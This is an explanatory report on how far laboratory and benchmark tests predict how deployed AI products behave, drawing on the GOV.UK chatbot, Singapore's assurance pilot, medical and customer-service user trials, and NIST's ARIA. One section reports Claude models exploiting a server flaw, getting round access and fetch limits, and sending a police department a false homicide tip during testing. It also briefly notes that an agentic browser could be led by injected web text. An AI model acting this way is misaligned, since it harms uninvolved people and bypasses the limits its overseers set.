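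According to the same account, the team set six criteria, including factual accuracy, completeness and reliability, and wanted each new version to improve at least one without making any of the others worse. In 2023, for instance, some questions failed because the relevant page was too long for the model, so the team began splitting pages into sections while keeping their headings. The team avoided patches for single questions because these would not work across hundreds of thousands of pages.

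*Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), by the Government Digital Service (GDS), describes the final step, a quiet launch of the chatbot in the GOV.UK app. For seven weeks anyone with the app could use the chatbot, but GDS didn't advertise it. This kept the number of users low, but the early users weren't a random sample, because they were people who explored the app and happened to find the chatbot. Performance may change as less confident users start using it.

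All of this is GDS's account of its own product. The 2023 experiment couldn't show whether people would have done just as well without a chatbot, because it didn't directly compare the chatbot with the site's ordinary search. The existing measures of search satisfaction weren't suitable for that comparison. But GDS's gradual release is a good model for other deployers. GDS found the accuracy problem while the chatbot had at most about a thousand users, and waited more than two years before opening it to everyone with the app.

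A system can make more errors in live use than it did in its pilot. The Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum cases. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), an investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that spot checks of summaries in live use found higher error rates than the pilot had. Experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July.

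### When the test itself causes harm

GOV.UK Chat can give a bad answer, but it can't file anyone's tax return. Agents with real tools can do damage while their developers are still testing them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
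- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields empty, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic informed the department on October 7.

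Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than incidents in cybersecurity tests that it had reported in July and September. In separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, with internet access on and some safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

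A form on a live website looks the same to an agent during a test as in real use, and the police officer who receives a tip through the form can't tell the difference either. Unlike people who join an opt-in trial, the owners of these websites hadn't agreed to take part. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

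The retailer's developers can do something similar by connecting the assistant to a copy of the order database and a fake payment system. If the assistant then refunds the wrong customer, no one loses money. But the fake system behaves only as its programmer expected. If it never times out halfway through a refund, as the real one does when it is busy, the team won't see whether the assistant tries again and refunds the customer twice.

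Shadow testing can bring a team closer to real conditions by running the new version in the background on live conversations, with its tools disabled and its replies hidden from customers. It works well for the first reply. After that the customer is answering the old version, so the test can't show how the new one would have handled the rest of the conversation.

When the assistant starts issuing real refunds, the retailer can begin with 1% of customers, require a clerk's approval for anything above £20, and have the payment system reject a second refund on the same order. These limits should be in ordinary code, not in the prompt. The retailer also has to compare the payment records with the conversations every day, since a customer who is refunded £60 for a £30 kettle may not report the error.

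## What a laboratory's tests tell the companies that build on its model

Long before the retailer tries its assistant on customers, the laboratory that trained the underlying model has tested the model and published results. It is tempting to conclude that because the laboratory tested the model, a product built on it is safe and good enough. That conclusion depends on four assumptions, and any of them can fail for the support assistant:

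| Assumption | What the laboratory may have tested | What the retailer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model version | The version it was about to release | An older or newer version, or one with extra training |
| Same instructions and tools | The model by itself, or with the laboratory's own prompt and tools | A refund policy, a document search, an order database and a payment system |
| Same kind of user | Prompts that researchers wrote or selected | Customers who write in a hurry and forget the order number |
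| Same standard of success | A correct answer, or a refusal to help with something harmful | The right refund for the right customer |

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) express a product's behaviour, *B*, as *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the model, *S* is the scaffolding (prompt, memory, retrieved documents, tools and interface) and *C* is the context (who uses the product, for which tasks and under whose oversight). A test of *M* alone can't determine *B* unless *S* and *C* stay the same or make no difference.

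Their example is a pair of medical tools that use the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first reply. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies, and wait for the answers, before recommending anything. The tools behave very differently, but no test of the shared model alone could show the difference.

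This argument proves that a gap is possible but does not show how large it is. If prompts and users usually made little difference, the laboratory's results would still be a good guide to the product. Estimating the gap requires measuring how much each assumption matters.

### What standard benchmarks leave out

Vishwarupe and colleagues first examined what 16 existing benchmarks measure, most of which test alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend. Two trained coders from outside the research team read the documentation and rated each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight properties that matter in real conversations. These included whether the benchmark tests how a model handles an incomplete request and whether the model has to remember what the user said earlier.

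None of the 16 benchmarks measured whether a reply helps the user check it, for example by citing a source or stating an assumption. Only τ-bench, the forerunner of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, even partly tested the user's control over how the model works. Coverage of the other properties was scattered. Only one benchmark fully measured whether a model adapts to a particular user, and a different one measured whether the user or the model has to clear up misunderstandings.

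A benchmark built from real conversations may still test only single replies. WildBench draws its tasks from more than a million logged chats, but it scores one reply to each task. Arena-Hard reuses prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people can talk to a model over several turns, but it leaves out the later turns. A deployer who reads that a benchmark contains "real user queries" may wrongly assume that it tests whole conversations.

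The coders agreed on 120 of their 128 ratings, but the researchers chose both the benchmarks and the properties. Every benchmark scored zero for helping users check replies, although one coder gave partial credit to a benchmark called HELM before the two settled on zero. The audit couldn't cover the private tests that laboratories also run. The result still matters to the retailer, because a high score on these benchmarks doesn't show whether an assistant will name the policy it relies on, which would give customers a chance to notice that the policy is out of date.

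### The same prompt with three models

The researchers then tested whether the scaffolding changes behaviour. They gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions, 12 of which left out something important. Each model answered every question under four system prompts, which made 180 transcripts:

- a plain prompt with no added instructions
- a prompt telling the model to ask about missing details before answering
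- a prompt telling it to propose a plan and wait for approval
- a prompt telling it to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer

Two coders, who didn't know which prompt had produced which reply, scored how well each reply helped the user check it. The table gives the average score, out of 2, on the 12 incomplete questions.

| Model | Plain | Ask first | Plan first | Help the user check |
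|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The last prompt raised all 12 of Claude's replies to the maximum score but left GPT-4o's average unchanged. Llama scored highest with no added instructions, although its differences could be due to chance (*p* = 0.063). If this pattern is general, a deployer can't assume that a safeguard that works in another company's product will work with a different model.

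The ranking of the models also changed. A deployer who compared them under the plain prompt would have chosen Llama for this quality, but Claude was far ahead under the prompt designed to produce it.

The GPT-4o result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. With only 12 replies per prompt, the experiment could have missed an improvement of about half a point, though not one as large as Claude's. The paper also includes a sample GPT-4o conversation from outside the experiment in which the same kind of prompt works as intended, and the reply gives a confidence level, lists its assumptions and suggests a blood test to check them. The paper doesn't explain why this behaviour was so rare in the experiment. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may follow such instructions more reliably.

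The score also measures only whether a reply contains features that help people check it, not whether anybody used them to catch a mistake, so Claude's jump mainly shows that it followed an instruction.

A deployer's prompt can make a model's behaviour better or worse than the laboratory found, so the deployer can't correct for the difference by subtracting a few points from the laboratory's score. Vishwarupe and colleagues write that evidence from a simpler setting gives only an upper bound for a deployed system, but their own data contradict this, since Claude did much better with the added instructions than without them.

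Claude Code's word limits and Commey's generic rules both lowered some scores, and safety instructions can have side effects too. AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)*, a case study of a voice system for training medical students in Singapore, reports that fixing one issue occasionally caused regressions elsewhere. The system had resisted direct attacks, and the testers advised checking several kinds of behaviour after each safety improvement.

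Tools and retrieved data can also cause failures that the model can't have on its own. The refund agent that listed a customer's internal flags had access to them only because a tool had returned the customer's profile. The laboratory can test whether its model tends to keep information confidential, but only the retailer knows what confidential information its order database will return.

### When the model changes

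Suppose the retailer has tested its own prompt and tools thoroughly, and then the laboratory releases a better model. Developers interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* reported that upgrading could break a working agent, because they had fitted the prompts, the surrounding code and even the evaluations to the old model's behavior. Some teams therefore kept the old model running alongside the new one.

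The paper gives only one team as an example, so it doesn't show how common this is. In its survey, 59% of deployed agents used more than one model, but only 22 people answered that question, and teams also combine models to save money or to handle speech. The problem is plausible, though, because Yang and colleagues found that new model versions sometimes behaved worse than the ones they replaced.

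A team can keep using the old model while it adapts, but only for as long as the laboratory offers that model. During that time, the laboratory's latest test results are for a model the team isn't using.

Fine-tuning changes the model that the laboratory tested, so the deployer has to recheck any safety behaviour it depends on. Of the 20 teams in the case studies, 14 used models without further training. Interviewees said that fine-tuning took a lot of work and that they would have to pay to repeat it whenever the model version changed.

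A lower score after an upgrade doesn't always mean a worse product, because evaluations can depend on the old model's habits. One of the retailer's test cases might require the words "not eligible for a refund". If the new model writes "we can't refund this one", the case fails even though the answer is right. Someone should read the failed transcripts before deciding to stay with the old model.

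Some deployers may not know which model they are using. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes HubSpot Breeze, a service that lets businesses build agents by filling in templates and automatically selects one of OpenAI's models. A shop that builds a support agent this way depends on both HubSpot and OpenAI, and may not know which of OpenAI's published results apply to its agent.

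### Different users and different standards of success

Laboratory prompts often contain everything the model needs, while customers leave things out. In the experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues, Claude's average score for dealing with missing details was 0.58 out of 2 on incomplete questions and 0.25 on complete ones. It is sensible for a model to do this more when details are missing, but a test with only complete questions would hardly have tested that behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues also found that many agents did worse when someone rephrased a request. Trials with members of the public, covered in the next section, most directly test the assumption that customers write prompts like the laboratory's.

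A laboratory's tests may also differ from a company's in the language they use. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that a Thai banking group's technology company had testers try its internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. A laboratory that tested only standard Thai and English would have missed the last two, which the company expected its staff to use.

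The laboratory and the deployer may disagree about what counts as a good answer, even if the model, prompt and users are the same. In the experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, changing only the grading criteria changed which model won.

A general score can also give too little weight to the fact that matters most. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives the example of a colonoscopy report. A standard measure of a summary's completeness may count every important claim equally. If the report contains 20 such claims and the summary leaves out only the number of polyps, the summary scores 95%, but a doctor who needs the polyp count can't use it.

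An application's success can depend on how people use its output. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes an imaginary rail company that uses AI to rank job applicants. Busy recruiters may look mainly at the names near the top, so both the order and the scores influence their decisions. A test of the model's accuracy wouldn't reveal this. Holmes and colleagues recommend that a company ask the people affected what matters to them, such as whether the tool saves time or creates rework, before deciding what to measure. They don't test whether this method leads to better decisions.

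### Singapore's pilot with outside testers

In February 2025, Singapore began an exercise to find out what testing finished applications involves. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's media and technology regulator, paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing companies. The deployers came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. The rules required an outside company to test the application itself, not just the model, and excluded prototypes not meant for release.

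Twelve of the 17 applications served the deployer's own staff, and five served customers or the public. A person checked or approved the work in 12 of the applications. Most did more than one kind of task. According to AI Verify Foundation (2025), 15 summarised text, 13 answered from retrieved documents, 12 extracted data and ten held conversations over several turns. Almost all were already in use, so this outside testing came after release for most of the deployers.

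Deployers worried most about inaccurate or fragile output, followed by breaches of industry rules and harmful content. Public benchmarks were little help, and testers rarely used them except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. They mostly built test cases for the particular product. People and models graded most of the results.

Two of the case studies show how specific the testing became:

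- AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes a tool at Changi General Hospital that summarises colonoscopy and tissue reports and then makes a recommendation under US guidelines. The testers scored the extraction of facts separately from the recommendation, which helps to tell a misread report from a misapplied guideline.
- AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes a chatbot for travellers at Changi Airport. One testing company used automated red teaming to map the chatbot's responses in six areas, while another simulated users with generated prompts.

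The most common difficulty was finding suitable test data, which 13 of the 17 participants called a major challenge. Getting access to the applications was also difficult. Ten testers used their own testing platforms, which were hard to install inside a deployer's network in the time available. They could avoid this if the deployer let them connect to the application from outside or gave them anonymised records. At least two deployers instead gave the tester access to a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.

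The foundation concluded that deployers should decide which risks matter in their own setting, expect to create their own test data, check intermediate steps as well as final answers, and compare model graders with human judgement. Van der Maden and colleagues reached similar conclusions from their interviews. The foundation also stressed that every stage of testing needed human experts.

AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants also asked for common standards under which two testers examining the same system would reach the same result. Until such standards exist, a deployer can't tell whether a good report reflects a good product or a lenient tester. Singapore announced an accreditation programme for testing companies in May 2026.

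By then a follow-on programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors. The latest 13 case studies include a retail chatbot, much like the invented retailer's, that answers only from approved company information. But AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) states that test results stay confidential between the deployer and the tester. Participants publish their methods and difficulties, which can help other companies test their own chatbots, but they don't publish how often the tested applications failed.

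### Why direct comparisons are scarce

The pilot is often good evidence about the practical work of testing, but it can't show how well a laboratory's results predict a product's, because the published material doesn't compare any application's results with the laboratory's results for the same model. The foundation started the pilot because it already believed that work on model safety was "necessary, but not sufficient".

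A direct comparison would score one behaviour, such as revealing personal data, by the same rule in the bare model and in a range of products built on it. Suppose the bare model fails on 1% of attempts. If the products fail on between 0.5% and 1.5%, the laboratory's figure is a useful guide. If their failure rates range from 0% to 20%, it is almost no help in predicting the rate for any one product. Repeating this with several models would show whether the model that did best in the laboratory also tends to make the best product.

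The experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues is a small step towards this, because it applied the same scoring rule to plain and modified versions of three models. But its "products" were single system prompts with no tools or real users. The interviews in *Measuring Agents in Production* show that upgrades can cause trouble, but don't measure how much. Holmes and colleagues offer only an argument. These sources give a deployer good reason to test its own product, but they don't show how much to discount the laboratory's results.

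### What deployers can find out

To judge how far a laboratory's results apply, the retailer needs to know how the laboratory got them. Laboratories publish much of this information in system cards, which describe a model or product and the tests it went through. Companies that turn models into agents usually publish less.

Staufer and colleagues collected public information about 30 widely used agents as it stood on December 31, 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, such as its safeguards and test results, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Agents for businesses had the largest share of empty entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents had published no results from their own safety tests.

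Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from laboratories that also make the underlying model. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent covers tests for invented facts, unfair treatment, attempts to get round its rules, and dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks. The retailer could use this as a list of things to test, but the results are for OpenAI's own combination of model, tools and safeguards.

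Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may give buyers "false assurance". For example, Perplexity's Comet, an agent that operates a web browser, could carry out a task without pausing for approval, but they found no published safety evaluation of Comet itself. In 2025, security researchers discovered that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as a command. How serious that is depends on what the browser lets the agent do next, which a test of the model alone can't show.

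A developer may have done testing even if its entry is empty. Staufer and colleagues used only public sources, and a large customer may be able to see more under a confidentiality agreement. They invited every developer to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Some developers may also have published more since the end of 2025.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a short form to accompany any claim that a model is aligned. It would record which tests the claim relies on, what prompt and tools the testers used, who the users were and which products the evidence covers. "Not measured" would be an acceptable answer. If the form marked long conversations "not measured", the retailer would know to test them itself, which would be more useful than another benchmark score. However, the form is voluntary, and a company with something to hide could leave most of it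 blank.

### What laboratories can test better

The laboratory's tests are still needed for questions that are mainly about the model, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The retailer lacks the experts and secure facilities to investigate these questions, and it wouldn't be sensible for every shop with a chatbot to try. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that many organisations lack the resources even to design their own process for checking an AI system.

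Laboratories can also examine a model in ways that most deployers can't, for example by testing it before they add safeguards. One thorough investigation serves everyone who builds on the model. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models. This reliance on a few models also means that a dangerous ability the laboratory overlooks, or a safety regression in a new version, could reach thousands of products at once.

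Defenders of model-level tests also point out that these tests are easy to repeat and allow fair comparisons between models, whereas every product is different. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree, but reply that a fair comparison can still measure the wrong thing. They suggest testing all models inside the same few standard scaffolds, which would keep the comparison fair and bring it closer to real use. A deployer could then use the results from the scaffold most like its own product to choose which models to try first, which would be better evidence than a leaderboard. It would still have to test its own prompt and tools.

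A laboratory's bad results are often more useful to a deployer than its good ones. If the laboratory reports that its model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in documents, the retailer knows to hide some in its support tickets and check whether the assistant follows them and makes a payment. The retailer should run this test even if the model resisted every such attack in the laboratory, because the laboratory has never seen the retailer's tickets and may not have given the model access to a payment system.

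## How test results compare with results among real users

Suppose the retailer has tested its own assistant, with its own prompt and tools, and 95% of the cases pass. The customers' messages in those cases were written for the test, whereas real customers may forget the order number, misread a reply or give up halfway. To find out how much this matters, researchers have given people and test systems the same tasks and compared the results.

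### A randomised trial of medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, using ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on what the person should do in each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

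Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

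| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of the three | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If chatbot users succeeded a third of the time, the control group succeeded about 47% of the time. All four groups chose the right course of action about 43% of the time. GPT-4o's 16-point lead over Llama 3 had almost disappeared, so a deployer who had picked GPT-4o because of it would have gained very little.

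The trial probably somewhat overstates the gap in identifying conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. This favours longer answers, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average. Participants were also imagining their illness, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or take more care over the reply. But the scoring can't explain why people with a chatbot did worse than people without one.

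These accuracy figures are out of date because the models are from 2024, but the transcripts still show how a correct answer can get lost.

### Where the information was lost

Some users never gave the chatbot all the relevant information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 users began with only part of it, and only seven of those added more symptoms later. Across the trial, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with more than 90% when they had the whole scenario.

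In at least a third of conversations, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition but the user's final answer didn't include one. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

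Doctors deal with incomplete descriptions by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient first says and the tidy case used in a test. It cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The retailer's tests leave out this questioning if every message already includes an order number.

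Scores on exam questions were no better a guide to results among real users. The researchers picked 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

### What is known about newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this trial with newer models. Several 2026 studies tested newer models on written cases, which can show whether the advice has improved but not whether people can use it:

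- Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, ran 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each. The best was right 74% of the time, and newer models were not better overall.
- *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health product, launched in January 2026. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies.
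- *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) replied to that test. It found that scores depended on the format of the test, by as much as 14.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Experts may do better than the public. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians received a model's answers, some deliberately wrong, to questions about skin conditions. The physicians became more accurate overall but sometimes relied on the wrong answers. A trial with members of the public and a current model could have much better results than the 2024 trial, or the same losses could recur even with a more knowledgeable chatbot.

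### Using a model to play the customer

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers often use simulated users. One model plays a customer, with instructions such as to return a kettle and ask for the refund on a gift card. A program passes messages between this model and the assistant until the conversation ends, then checks the order database. A retailer could run a thousand forty-message conversations without recruiting anybody, so simulation is one of the few affordable ways to look for errors that appear late in long sessions.

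Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with simulated patients in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, which showed only part of the drop in performance seen with real users. They chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, about the same as the models alone, so the simulation did not show the drop on this measure.

The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another for choosing what to do, real people scored only two to three points higher. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated. The simulated patients' choices varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

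### Simulated and real customers on the same tasks

Two studies compared simulated users with real people on customer service tasks from τ-bench. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared people with 31 simulators. In both studies, participants read a sheet describing what the customer wanted and then talked to the agent.

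| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18, retail | 165, retail and airline |
| People | About 40 in most of nine groups | 451 |
| Model behind the agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated users | 50%, by choice of tasks | Up to 77.8% |

The agent did better with most of the general-purpose simulators in the larger study than it did with people, by as much as 14 points. The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages contained polite phrases, compared with 15% of people's messages, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators also tended to give all their details at once, whereas a person might write only that they need help with a return.

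The average can look about right while the details are wrong. Seshadri and colleagues chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. They then measured the typical size of the error:

*E* = Σ *wᵢ* |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

Here *hᵢ* is the success rate with people at level *i*, *sᵢ* is the rate with simulated users, and *wᵢ* is that level's share of the human conversations. For US participants *E* was 15.1 points, even though the overall averages differed by only about five points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulated user, and only 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three out of five simulated runs.

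Some of the error at the hardest level comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row in about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so new simulated runs would probably have included some successes too.

Simulated users can also hide differences between groups of customers. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. A retailer that tested with one simulated customer would get a single success rate, which would not show this gap. That rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer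 raised the same agent's score from 67.0% to 75.9%.

The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users but only 24% of those with human users, and the user alone for 40% and 62%, respectively. A team that fixed only the faults it saw in simulation would spend its time on the agent's execution and might never improve how the agent handles a vague or mistaken customer.

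I suspect both studies somewhat underestimate how well the agent would do with real customers. A paid participant can skip a line of the instruction sheet and forget to ask for the second refund, which counts as a failure for the agent. A customer with a broken kettle is less likely to forget why they got in touch. But real customers can be difficult in other ways, such as being angry or not having the order number.

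### Better simulators

Telling a model to act more like a real customer may not help. When Zhou and colleagues added their findings about human behaviour to GPT-5-mini's instructions, some of its habits became more human, but the error in predicted success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic either.

Training a model to imitate users looks more promising. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports an error of 6.9 points on τ-bench for its trained simulator, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5. When Zhou and colleagues compared separate groups of people with one another, the error was 8.1 points, so the trained simulator may already be close to the best anyone could expect on these tasks. It still needs testing on products whose customers make different kinds of requests.

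*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) checked whether simulated conversations sounded human. Its trained simulator passed 71.8% of the time, compared with 10.2% for the best ordinary assistant, GPT-5.6 Sol. All the real conversations passed.

Other studies found simulated users convincing. Reviewers for *AppWorld-UL* (2026) judged only 4 of 312 simulated replies to be wrong. But even when each reply is plausible on its own, the replies as a whole can be far more patient and complete than people's. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, that a simulator should reproduce not just how many conversations fail, but also which ones and how.

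Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. The retailer would need about 160 conversations with people and 160 simulated ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 63.6% and 77.8%.

Neither τ-bench study settles whether simulation can show which of two versions of a product is better, because each had people talk to only one agent. If a simulator overstates both versions' scores by ten points, it will still rank them correctly, but it may rank them wrongly if it overstates the score of a version that asks few questions more than that of a version that asks many.

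### Three levels of testing in NIST's pilot

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot run by NIST, the US standards agency. Five organisations submitted seven applications, which had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan trips. NIST tested them at three levels. Model testing used a few fixed prompts, red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, and field testers used them for ordinary requests of their own. NIST included field testing to learn what content people encounter in regular use, how often they encounter it, and whom it helps or harms.

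Annotators then answered questions about the conversations, and NIST converted their answers into scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications. Some questions applied at only one or two levels, so the table averages the scores for the five questions that annotators answered at all three levels.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
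|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Television guide | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Meal planner | 6.3 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, but the levels for a single application can be compared. For the trip planner and the television guide, the fixed prompts found the least risk, so a team that used only those prompts would have underestimated it. For the meal planner, they found by far the most. Its eight prompts were all about burgers and hot dogs, and included a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for "the more raw, the better". Field testers may have asked for easier meals. Fixed prompts can therefore make a product look safer or more dangerous than it is in ordinary use, depending on who wrote them.

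Field testers also disagreed with the annotators. Their ratings implied less risk than the annotators' scores for the trip planner (1.7 against 3.1) and the meal planner (2.0 against 3.6), but more for the television guide (5.0 against 3.6). Some of the questions behind these scores differed between the two groups. In an early round of 741 judgements about whether an application had broken its rules, the annotators couldn't decide in 111.

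NIST offers these scores as examples of a method, and three applications are too few to show which level best predicts harm. The agency has since started a separate benchmark programme. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST warned against assuming early scores predict performance in all real-world uses.

### A proposal for collecting evidence from use

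In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026), who helped plan the ARIA pilot, propose something similar on a much larger scale. The "testing sandbox" of FRAME, a forum based at Virginia State University, would give thousands of remote participants realistic tasks with commercial AI products. It would record whether they used or ignored the AI, how many steps they took, when they overrode its advice and whether they returned to their old way of working. Scripted chatbot sessions would run through the same scenarios, and people and a model grader would score both sets of sessions by the same rules. A "metrics hub" would turn the results into regular figures on matters such as rework and over-reliance.

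The paired design is useful to a deployer because it compares scripted tests with sessions involving people. If nearly all of the retailer's scripted sessions end in a correct refund but a third of participants give up and phone the shop, that difference is evidence that ordinary test suites don't provide. However, participants would still be doing set tasks, which sponsors would help choose.

FRAME does not appear to have published any trial results, so nobody can yet say whether its figures would predict what happens inside a particular company better than a small trial with that company's own customers would.

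### Tasks that a program can check

Automatic tests are most informative for tasks such as coding, where a program can check the result directly, regardless of the developer's tone. Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to coding. Simulated developers may also be harder to tell from real ones in coding tasks. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators saw 156 pairs of coding sessions and tried to pick the session with a real user in each pair. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time, which is not reliably different from guessing.

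A function that calculates refunds can pass every test and still fail on a discounted bundle that nobody thought to include. It can also do exactly what the developer asked for but not what they meant. Tests of the finished code also don't measure what it was like to work with the coding assistant, so they wouldn't have caught Claude Code telling its users to go to sleep.

Customer-service benchmarks use a similar check. τ-bench compares the order database at the end of a conversation with the expected result, and people often disagree with the outcome of this check. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, users thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those it marked as successes.

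The check may have been right in some of those cases, since a customer may be pleased with a promise that nobody will keep. But it doesn't measure whether the agent explained a correct refusal clearly. A simulated user can also cause a false pass. *ARGUS* (2026) gives examples in which the database ended up correct only because the simulated customer broke its own instructions by taking a shortcut.

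In a trial, the retailer can compare the payment record with what the customer says happened and read the conversations where the two differ. If the refund was issued correctly but the customer believes it was refused, the assistant's explanation needs work.
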